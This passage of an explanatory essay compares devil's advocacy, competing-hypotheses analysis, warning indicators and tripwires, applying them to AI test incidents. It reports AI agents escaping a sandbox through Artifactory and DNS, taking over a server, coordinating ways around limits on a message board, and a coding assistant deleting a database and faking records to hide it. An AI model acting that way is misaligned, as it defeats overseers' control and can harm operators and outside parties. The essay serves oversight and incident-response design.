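It is easy to leave out the requirement that someone answer the advocate. American intelligence also failed to foresee the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, and William Colby, the CIA's director, wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus. One of his deputies, General Daniel Graham, suggested printing an advocate's "artificial" dissent as an annex to reports. An official asked what anyone could do with such a dissent except "ask the policymakers to worry about it". This is a fair objection to an annex, but it is much weaker if someone has to answer the advocate.

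Colby's staff studied the use of devil's advocates for most of 1974, but nothing came of it. Most of the managers they interviewed thought that analysts could handle disagreements better among themselves. The staff noted that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real impact. Even some sceptics would have accepted an advocate where the consequences of being wrong were very serious. The same reasoning justifies a low threshold for acting on a warning of a large loss.

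In dialectical inquiry, a related method, two sides argue for opposed plans from the same data. The main difference, as Cosier explains, is that dialectical inquiry requires an alternative plan and devil's advocacy does not. Suppose the invented retailer plans to switch its refund agent back on with a new check on refund amounts. A devil's advocate would ask how anyone knows that customers can't talk the agent into something else. In a dialectical inquiry, a second team would take the same payment logs, assume that the real fault is that the agent obeys customers, and propose leaving it off and hiring two clerks. The teams would then debate which assumption the logs support.

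### Assigned critics against no critics

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students work on a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or an ordinary search for consensus. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote recommendations, the other half criticised them, and the first half revised them. In the dialectical groups, the second half had to build a rival plan on assumptions opposite to the first half's. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision, which matters if the same people then have to carry it out.

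Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to explain the advantage. Groups that used either method did significantly better than the average of their own members working alone, but consensus groups did not. The structured argument seems to have helped groups use what their members already knew.

It is less clear which of the two methods is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, tested them with 25 groups doing a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to finish their plans.

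Charles Schwenk combined the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) review of research on conflict in teams, he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. This supports appointing an advocate when the alternative is no organised criticism, but it doesn't show whether an advocate is as useful as a genuine dissenter.

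### Assigned critics against real ones

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in two studies published in 2001. To separate the dissenter's sincerity from the quality of the arguments, they kept the arguments identical and preprogrammed and varied only whether the dissent was real or assigned, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants then listed their thoughts, which the researchers coded. In the first study, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original opinion. Authentic dissent led to more original thinking.

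In the second study, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. They compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one who openly disagreed with the assigned position, and one who openly agreed with it. People who heard the genuine dissenter did better than those who heard any of the three advocates.

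The result for the last advocate is the most surprising, because that person did hold the minority view. Presenting that view as a role seems to have weakened it. A manager who makes a real doubter the official devil's advocate may therefore weaken their dissent.

*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, suggests one reason is that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. It is also rational to give an advocate's objection less weight. If a colleague has seen the same evidence and sincerely disagrees, you have some reason to think you missed something. An advocate would have objected either way, so the objection alone is not evidence that you are wrong. But you still think up replies, and if they seem good enough, you may leave the meeting more confident than when it began. You can also tell yourself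 that you have considered the other side.

An experiment that Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey published in 2002 fits this explanation. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option at the start, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. People usually look for information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement prevented this better than an advocate did. Confidence was an important part of why, so disagreement probably works largely by making people less sure of themselves.

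Real disagreement doesn't always help, however. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from it when group members held different facts. In a larger experiment in 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also divided information among the members of 135 groups of three. Groups that disagreed at the start found the right answer more often, even when none of their members had favoured it. Outside the laboratory, De Dreu and Weingart found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse, although this may be partly because failing teams have more to argue about.

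### Israel's permanent devil's advocate

Israeli military intelligence has a unit that serves as its official critic. Al Majalla reports that military intelligence created the unit in 1974, after the previous year's failure, on the recommendation of an official inquiry. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning* (Roll, 2025) lists four recommendations from that inquiry, and the unit is not among them. The unit is formally called the Department of Control, but many Israelis know it as *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true.

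*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) gives the most favourable description of the unit. Until 2006, Yosef Kuperwasser ran the research division, whose work the unit criticised. He described the unit's staff as experienced, creative and well respected. Their memos went straight to the office of the intelligence chief and to all major decision-makers. They also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that the rest of the defence establishment thought unlikely. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo against their own department's conclusions, but few did. Kuperwasser suggested that this might be because the official assessments already included their views, though research on why employees stay silent suggests that some may have disagreed and not said so.

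INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 Hebrew book about the unit, gives a more mixed picture. The book, whose authors had access to internal documents, some still classified, describes five decades in which the unit's effectiveness rose and fell. The unit was most effective when the intelligence chief trusted its head. Its criticism strained relations with the analysts, some of whom took it personally, and its small staff could not keep up with the volume of material.

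The unit had correctly argued that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had Iranian missiles that could hit ships. Naval intelligence denied this, and during the 2006 war in Lebanon an Israeli ship sailed off the coast with its anti-missile system inactive. A missile struck the ship and killed four people. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* gives this as an example of the advocate's opinion making an impact, but that seems overstated because the warning did not protect the crew.

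### What the unit warned before 7 October 2023

The unit's head also warned of trouble from Hamas four times in the weeks before its attack from Gaza, according to the officer's own letter of 3 December 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarised the letter, which Israel's Channel 12 had obtained.

| Date | Form of the warning | Audience |
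|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Written paper | Military and political decision-makers |
| 26 September | Second written paper | The same |
| 26 September | Speech at an annual strategic assessment | Military intelligence |
| 27 September | Argument in a weekly debate | The head of military intelligence |

The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority showed signs of recovery. The published passages give no date, place or method of attack. A reader who believed them would have expected trouble, but not thousands of people coming through the border fence.

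The officer wrote that the papers "were widely distributed", but nobody has established who read them. The head of military intelligence presided over the debate on 27 September, so at least one person with authority heard the argument. No published account describes a reply to the officer or any action that followed. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that the first known request by a senior leader for a sceptical review came on the morning of the attack. The army's chief of staff, woken at 3:30, about three hours before the attack began, told military intelligence to look at its information again without assuming that Hamas didn't want a war.

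The official evidence is more limited. The army published findings from its own review in February 2025. According to Roll's summary, officers had information that contradicted their view of Hamas, even in the last hours before the attack, but did not use it to question their assumptions. This is consistent with the officer's account but does not confirm it. When Roll was writing in June 2025, the government had still not set up an independent commission.

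The letter was also written two months after the attack, when its writer had strong reason to remember the warnings as clear. An inquiry could easily check how clear they were, since the two papers presumably still exist. It should also count the unit's other warnings, because a unit that regularly warns of unlikely disasters will usually be wrong.

### A critic who can only write memos

Hanauer and Connell report that by 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. They call this inadequate but doubt that more staff would have changed the outcome, because senior officers were unwilling to believe anything that contradicted their view of Hamas. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) puts more of the blame on elected leaders, whose priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings.

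Others blame devil's advocacy itself. In *On Surprise, Framing and Intelligence Research* (2025), Hertz argues that analysts had adopted a frame so blinding that an "artificial mechanism" like the unit could not challenge it. Bar-Joseph's *Between Two Failures* (2025) also concludes that internal checks on research failed in 2023, as they had in 1973. Kuperwasser, too, has become less satisfied with the system. In *The "Perfect Storm"* (2025), he calls on military intelligence to rethink how it trains and checks its analysts, and stresses organisational culture.

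Nemeth's experiments seem to explain part of this. The officer apparently believed the warning, but everyone who received it knew that disagreeing was the officer's job, much like the advocate in the experiments who openly agreed with the assigned position. But sincerity would not have been enough. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had also been warning that Hamas was training to carry out an invasion plan Israel had already obtained. The sergeant had not been assigned to disagree and had much more specific evidence, but a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me."

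The same organisation ignored an official critic and a genuine dissenter within weeks of each other. In both cases, nobody had to act on the warning. The warnings would also have been stronger together, because the officer had a reason why Hamas might attack soon and the sergeant had evidence of how. If someone had been required to respond to the officer's paper by looking for signs of preparation, they might well have found the sergeant's evidence.

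The right to demand an answer, or to make someone look for a particular piece of evidence, would have helped the Israeli unit more than extra staff. It would also do much less harm than a veto, because giving a veto to a devil's advocate who is usually wrong would do a lot of damage.

### Deciding whether to resume an AI test

Suppose an AI company has suspended a hacking test because agents took control of an internal server. Engineers have rebuilt the server, and the head of research wants to resume tomorrow. OpenAI was in a similar position before the restart of 7 July 2026.

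The company should look for a genuine dissenter before appointing a devil's advocate. Before any meeting, someone outside the research team privately asks each person who handled the incident whether they would restart and what worries them. Anyone with serious doubts then argues their own case, without being labelled a devil's advocate. The company appoints an advocate only if it finds no such person, and chooses someone from another team with the technical knowledge to read the logs.

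The advocate gets a working day, the original logs, the notes from earlier alerts, and permission to question the on-call staff. The resulting paper goes to the person who will decide and to a director with no release date to meet. The advocate cannot forbid the restart but can hold it for up to two days while someone answers these questions in writing:

| Question | An answer that is not good enough |
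|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and which parts can nobody explain? | "They exploited a flaw in the server." |
| What stops the behaviour from returning by another route? | "We rebuilt the server." |
| What did earlier alerts about this test find, and have the people deciding read the notes? | "The on-call team looked into it." |
| Who outside the company could be harmed if we are wrong? | "The agents are in a sandbox." |
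| What do we lose by waiting three more days? | "The schedule is tight." |

At OpenAI the third question might have mattered most, because the leaders didn't know what the on-call staff had found in June. But anyone can write good questions for an incident after reading how it ended. A company should test its list of questions on several past restarts, including ones that went well, to see how often the questions would have caused needless delay.

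How often the advocate objects also matters. Suppose 5% of proposed restarts are dangerous, and waiting loses the company 1 unit but avoids a loss of 10 if the restart is dangerous. The company should then wait whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If the advocate objects strongly to every restart, an objection leaves the chance at 5%, and the decision-maker is right to ignore it. If the advocate objects strongly to 80% of the dangerous restarts and 20% of the safe ones, an objection raises the chance to about 17%, and the company should wait. When that advocate reports no serious objection, the chance falls to about 1.3%. Advocates should therefore be free to write that they looked for a problem and couldn't find one, and should mark which of their arguments they believe.

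A company can tell from its own records whether the role has become a ritual. The advocate may be appointed after the restart has been scheduled, the job may always go to the same junior employee, or the written answers may only restate the plan. A worse sign is a decision-maker who cites the exercise as a reason for confidence, since the experiments suggest that a role-player may produce this very confidence. The simplest check is to compare each plan before and after the advocate saw it. If twenty restarts in a row have gone ahead as first proposed, with no added check or delay, either none of the plans needed changing or the decision-makers were ignoring the advocate.

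## Structured analysis of the evidence

Intelligence services teach analysts to write down their reasoning in fixed steps, called structured analytic techniques, so that critics can challenge it. Writing it down also helps the analysts, because few people can keep four explanations and twenty reports in mind at once, and those who try tend to notice whatever fits the explanation they thought of first. In the United States, these techniques were mostly optional until the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 law then made them mandatory, but Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) complain in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that hardly anyone had tested whether they worked.

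### Heuer's eight steps

One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores each piece of evidence against several explanations and looks for what counts against each. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The version that Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* has eight steps:

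1. List all the possible explanations, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the evidence, including things that should have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Mark each cell "consistent", "inconsistent" or "not applicable", and note any assumptions.
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between the explanations, and reconsider the list of explanations.
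5. Count the inconsistent marks under each explanation. The one with the fewest is provisionally the most likely.
6. Ask whether the answer would change if a few crucial items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, and why you rejected the others.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Step 5 leaves out supporting evidence. This has some appeal, because evidence that fits a favourite explanation often fits its rivals too. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. One conflicting fact rarely refutes a claim about a particular case, such as "an attacker is in our network".

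### A worked alert

Suppose a monitoring tool reports that a machine running an AI test is exchanging data with an outside address. The engineers think of three explanations: the tool is faulty and has mislabelled harmless traffic, an outside attacker has got into the machine, or the model is acting beyond its limits. For each of five pieces of evidence, they estimate how often they would see it if each explanation were true. They mark the evidence inconsistent (I) with an explanation if they would see it less than a third of the time.

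| Evidence | Faulty tool | Outside attacker | Model beyond its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises the address | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A second monitoring tool recorded the same traffic | 10% (I) | 90% | 90% |
| The traffic appears only while the test is running | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Most of the traffic is downloads | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| The model's written reasoning never mentions the address | 90% | 90% | 30% (I) |
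| **Inconsistent items** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

Step 4 removes the unfamiliar address because it is equally likely under all three explanations. The second tool's record is strong evidence against a fault but doesn't help distinguish an attacker from the model. The timing and the downloads suggest it was the model, although the model didn't mention the address, which is evidence against that explanation.

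Counting inconsistencies ranks an attacker as the most likely explanation, mainly because an attacker could do almost anything, so hardly any evidence is inconsistent with one. The method therefore favours vague explanations. Its result also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. If the engineers mark everything below a half as inconsistent, the attacker explanation has two inconsistencies and ranks last.

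Bayes' rule uses all the numbers in the table. For each explanation, the engineers multiply together the percentages in its column and its base rate among alerts of this kind, then scale the three products to add up to 100%. If 90 of the last 100 such alerts came from faulty tools, 9 from models and 1 from an attacker, the base rates are 90%, 9% and 1%.

| Method | Faulty tool | Outside attacker | Model beyond its limits |
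|---|---|---|---|
| Counting inconsistent items | 1 | 0 (most likely) | 1 |
| Bayes' rule, if all three were equally common | 6% | 37% | 56% |
| Bayes' rule, with the real base rates | 52% | 3% | 45% |

Counting leads to the wrong explanation even with equal base rates, because it leaves out how much better the model accounts for the timing and the downloads. With the real base rates, the explanation chosen by counting is the least likely of the three. Multiplying can also mislead, because it treats the items as independent clues. If models download files only during tests, the timing and the downloads are partly the same clue, and the engineers should give them less combined weight.

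Step 6 is more useful than the count. If both monitoring tools take their data from the same source, one fault could show up in both. Raising that cell from 10% to 80% raises the chance of a fault to 90% and lowers the chance that the model is responsible to 10%. The engineers should find out where the second tool gets its data and pause the model while they check. When the possible loss is large, even 10% is well above the threshold for a pause that causes little disruption. If the traffic continues during the pause, the model is probably not the cause.

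*Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* recommends a similar use of ACH in responding to cyber incidents, with investigators using the table to look for evidence that would rule out an explanation.

### Tests on working analysts

Dhami and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, into two groups. One group took a half-day course in ACH and then used it, while the other worked however they liked. Both groups judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the most likely tribe.

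| | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached the conclusion their own working pointed to | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

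ACH made the analysts' work look more careful without making their answers more accurate, and it seems to have drawn their attention away from base rates, which its table leaves out. But only 5 of the 25 followed the rule of counting only the evidence inconsistent with each hypothesis. Another 19 weighed the evidence for and against, which is closer to Bayes' rule but isn't ACH. The experiment therefore shows what people do after a short course in ACH, which is mostly what a company would want to know when deciding whether to train its on-call staff. It doesn't show how well the method works when people follow it exactly.

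Groups of 25 are too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The task was also much tidier than real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. They may be right, but their task named all four tribes, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. That might be its biggest benefit for an engineer who has already settled on "software update" as the explanation.

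Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for each tribe. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The ACH group judged the usefulness of evidence much better. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. However, within the ACH group, the analysts who rated the evidence best were no more accurate than the others.

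The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's numbers with the nearest set that did add up. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This correction cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 corrected answers cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%.

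That reduction is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, better than the typical analyst even after the correction. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and it reduced the error of randomly generated answers about as much. But the analysts' averaged answers also ranked the tribes more accurately as more people contributed, which didn't happen with random answers, so the averages reflected some real knowledge. Most of the reduction in error came from the first two or three people. An on-call team could use this method in a few minutes by having three engineers privately write down a probability for each explanation, then correcting and averaging the numbers.

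Other tests of ACH have mostly been disappointing. An early exception was a comparison in 2000 by Robert Folker of the US Air Force, which found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reported an experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those without professional experience of analysis. The experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with.

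A later British experiment used a disguised form of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons to test the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to intelligence staff. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence swayed people. But the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it is weak evidence that ACH does nothing. In a larger test, reported in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case. Those who had learned ACH judged the suspect's guilt much as the others did, and only about a third of them used the table. A review of six experiments concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and advised intelligence agencies not to require it.

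ACH may also correct a problem that many analysts don't have. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked through short cases, two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. The layout of Heuer's table, which puts the explanations in columns, may also be a poor choice. In an experiment with 161 people at a British university, those who saw the explanations in rows were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone than those who saw them in columns. The finding needs replication, but a company could change the layout of its tables at no cost.

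### A record that others can check

Defenders of ACH can reply that it is meant to document analysts' reasoning as well as improve accuracy. Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, recommends it for controversial questions, when analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgement. A reviewer could quickly see from the engineers' table that the answer depends on whether the second monitoring tool is independent of the first. A reviewer who had only a short report saying "probably a tool fault" would miss this.

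A table could also help prevent a warning from being lost when shifts change. Someone at OpenAI would have had to read it, but a row with the entry "agents in separate runs are leaving each other messages" would have been harder to lose than the on-call staff's advice in June that the run did not have to stop.

The strongest evidence against this defence is that 9 of the 25 ACH users in Dhami and colleagues' experiment reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. A reviewer who relied on such a table would misunderstand how the analyst decided. But the researchers could see the mismatch only because the analysts had written everything down, and a supervisor who noticed it could have sent the work back. None of these experiments measured whether reviewers catch more mistakes with an ACH table than with an ordinary memo, so the defence is plausible but untested.

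It also doesn't justify step 5. If a company kept the list of explanations, the table and the check on crucial items, but replaced the count with rough probabilities and a base rate, the record would be just as easy to check.

### Listing the signs in advance

ACH starts once something odd has happened. With indications-and-warning methods, analysts decide beforehand which signs would show that a particular danger is developing, and then watch for them. American intelligence developed these methods after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. The main advantage is that analysts choose the signs before they have a deadline to meet or a favourite explanation to protect. Analysts can still explain a sign away when it appears, as Israeli military intelligence did in 1973 when it attributed the troops massing at the Suez Canal to an exercise.

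In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed using these methods to watch for loss of control, in which an AI system goes beyond its limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) calls a sign on the list an "indicator" and a documented case of it an "indication". The table compares the paper's seven proposed indicators with OpenAI's published record from the weeks around the Hugging Face break-in.

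| Indicator | What to watch for | Was it present between May and July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming: secretly pursuing other goals while seeming to obey | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented justifications | Not clearly. One agent wrote openly that its attack was "arguably unauthorized" |
| Manipulation: exploiting people, or coordinating with other AI systems to escape controls | Behaviour that changes with the user, joint attempts to gain access | Yes. Agents shared ways around their limits on a message board |
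| Deception: creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use | Possibly. In a separate case, a model put a file online so that it could cite it |
| Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown or correction | Hidden errors, old behaviour returning after a safety update | Unclear. Agents set up a new message board after engineers rebuilt the server |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests | Yes. Agents reached the internet in May and took over a server in June |
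| Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal | Meeting a target by harmful or unintended means | Yes, but only at the break-in, when agents hunted for the answers to their tasks |
| Model and behaviour drift: gradual loss of good behaviour | Unlogged changes to a model, weaker compliance with safety rules | Possibly. Forbidden communication rose during a training run, but OpenAI noticed only afterwards |

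Some indicators are much easier to monitor than others. Software can search network logs for unexpected connections, but scheming shows up mainly in a model's written reasoning, which may leave out the model's real reasons. Because models may behave better when they recognise a test, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want companies to keep monitoring them after release.

### Combining the indicators

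The proposal combines the indicators into a warning scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Level 3, "high", includes two or more indicators in the same system. Level 4, "severe", includes three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have broken down and people are being harmed on a large scale.

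Requiring several indicators makes sense if they are independent. Suppose 1% of test runs are dangerous, and each of two indicators appears in 80% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. Seeing one indicator raises the chance of danger to 14%. If the indicators are independent, seeing both raises it to 72%. But suppose a badly configured test tends to set off both, so that half of the safe runs with one indicator also show the other. Seeing both then raises the chance of danger to only 21%, not much more than seeing one alone.

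The seven indicators overlap enough that one incident can count under several of them. In one of the proposal's examples, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025, against repeated instructions, and then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, although all three labels describe much the same cover-up. They also join the conditions for each level with "and/or", so it is unclear whether meeting one condition is enough. If one is enough, this case alone had already put the scale at Level 4 before the scale was published, and the scale could give little further warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say what the current level is.

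The proposal came out of four closed-door discussions with AI companies and researchers, follow-up interviews, and two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out an imagined crisis. The exercises exposed gaps in people's understanding of loss of control, but they did not test the indicators. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report how many dangerous systems the indicators would catch or how often they would raise false alarms.

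### Would the list have helped in June?

The alert of 27 June is a fair test of the scale because the proposal was published four months earlier, so nobody could have fitted it to the incident. Responders found agents exchanging messages and using a server to get into the network. These look like two indicators in the same system, which would make the incident Level 3. But it also happened during a controlled test, which is Level 1, "low". The on-call staff could have used the scale to justify either waking an executive or letting the run continue.

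Staff also noticed the main signs without a list, in May and again in June. A list could at most have led them to report the message board as a known danger sign instead of treating it as one more oddity. The leaders who restarted the tests might then have heard about it. But agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks and seek extra permissions, so the indicator for unauthorised resources would go off in nearly every run unless the company first wrote down what each test allows.

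Signs are easy to match to indicators once the outcome is known, and several of the matches in the table are debatable. To test the indicators, a company could have assessors look for them in the logs of perhaps 200 past test runs, with the endings removed to prevent hindsight bias. It could then compare how often each indicator appeared in dangerous and harmless runs, which would also give it the numbers it needs for Bayes' rule.

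## Tripwires: deciding in advance when to stop

Staff with a good list of indicators know what to watch for, but when a sign appears they still have to decide what to do, perhaps at two in the morning with a release due. A tripwire lets people make that decision weeks or months earlier by fixing both a condition and the response it triggers.

People write a tripwire rule, like a list of indicators, before they have a deadline to meet or an explanation to defend. They can apply it without contradicting a colleague, and an engineer who stops a test because of it appears to be following instructions rather than being alarmist. At the invented retailer, a rule suspending the agent after any refund above €200 would have switched it off on 2 March, 18 days before the engineers did.

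Someone may still have to judge whether a tripwire's condition has been met, and the pressures that delay ordinary decisions can affect that judgement too.

### The psychology of if-then plans

Psychologists have mostly studied the personal version of a tripwire, which they call an implementation intention. It adds a cue and an action to a goal, so "I want to exercise more" becomes "If I finish lunch on a workday, I will go for a walk." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that such a plan creates a strong mental link between the situation and the response, so the cue triggers the action. The person doesn't have to deliberate at the moment when excuses come most easily.

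*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one.

Later work reduced this figure. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* reports that a 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests and found an average effect of 0.36, or 0.27 for behaviour alone. Journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. One correction for this left the overall average almost unchanged at 0.35, but another cut it to 0.15. At 0.15, the average planner would do better than only 56% of people without a plan.

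Two field studies show that the effect of planning varies greatly with the setting. Among 114 women at an English medical practice, 92% of those who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended, compared with 69% of the others. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, researchers assigned some of 287,228 registered Democrats to get calls asking them to plan their trip to the polls. Turnout was 43.8% in that group and 42.9% among those assigned no call. The women were already keen to attend, and the 2024 analysis also found larger effects among motivated people and those who rehearsed their plans.

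None of these studies tested a company's rule, where one team writes the rule, a monitor or an engineer detects the cue, and someone else may have to act. The mental link forms in the person who made the plan, so an on-call engineer who has never read it gets no benefit. The women also wanted their screening, whereas some people in a company may not want to stop.

Unlike a person, a company can have software carry out the response, prevent anyone with a release date to meet from overriding it, and make staff practise. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers write clear escalation protocols and hold regular exercises. The experiments support using specific cues and specific actions, but nobody should expect their figures, including the effect of 0.27, to hold in a company.

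### The parts of a tripwire

A working tripwire needs an observable condition, a way to measure it, an owner, someone with the authority to halt, a fixed action, a deadline and a rule for restarting. Here is one for an AI agent that reaches the internet from a closed test:

| Part | The rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | An agent in a test registered as offline exchanges any data with an address outside the company. Traffic through a shared server counts, and so do lookups of web addresses. |
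| Measurement | A separate system, which no agent can reach, collects the network logs. Once a week, staff send a fake escape signal to check that the alarm works. |
| Owner | The head of security keeps the rule up to date and reports every use of it to the board. |
| Authority to halt | The on-call security engineer can halt the run alone. Nobody on the research team can overrule the halt. |
| Fixed action | Software freezes every agent in the run, cuts the run's network access and saves the logs. |
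| Deadline | The software has one minute. If it fails, the engineer stops the run by hand within 15 minutes of the alert. The company tells any outside organisation that the agent contacted within 24 hours. |
| Restart | If the engineer can prove that the alarm was false, the engineer records the proof and restarts the run. Otherwise the head of security and a director with no release date to meet must both sign, after reading how the agent got out, what it did, what earlier alerts about the model found, and what would stop it from using another route. |

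The condition needs the most care. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents reached the internet by making Artifactory, a server they were allowed to use, send requests for them. In September 2026, another OpenAI model got out through DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. A rule that covered only direct connections could have missed both escapes. Both routes are easy to include now, but a future model may find one nobody has thought of, so the rule covers any exchange of data instead of listing forbidden methods.

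The fixed action is a pause because pausing a run is less disruptive than cancelling it, and so is justified at a much lower probability of danger. The run also stays paused if the engineer does nothing, whereas with an ordinary alert it continues if the engineer is asleep, distracted or afraid to annoy the researchers.

A halt may achieve little without a restart rule, as OpenAI's resumption of testing on 7 July showed. The rule above would have required OpenAI's leaders to read what the on-call staff had found in June, though it was written with hindsight.

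### From if-then commitments to company frameworks

In AI policy, the tripwire is usually something a model could do, so that developers can stop before any incident. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop this approach in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay releasing or even developing it until certain safeguards are in place.

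Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer would have to act if the model gave a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests "substantial" might mean more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such help from it, and could store it only where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it.

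Nobody can directly test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because the test would involve making one. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that does well may lack it too. Karnofsky therefore suggests that developers leave a buffer by acting once tests show that the capability is near.

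He hoped such commitments would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who expected dangerous models soon would expect safeguards soon too, while skeptics would expect the commitments to require little more than testing.

Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now has two main levels. OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards while developing it, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

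By the standards of the table above, this framework has a condition and an owner, but its action is vague. Someone has to decide what "sufficiently" means after the model has met the condition, and the leaders who decide also want to release the model. OpenAI's first framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, was more exact, though it still relied on scores that OpenAI assigned. With safeguards in place, a model had to score "medium" or below to be released and "high" or below to be developed further.

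### What rules required and what OpenAI chose in 2026

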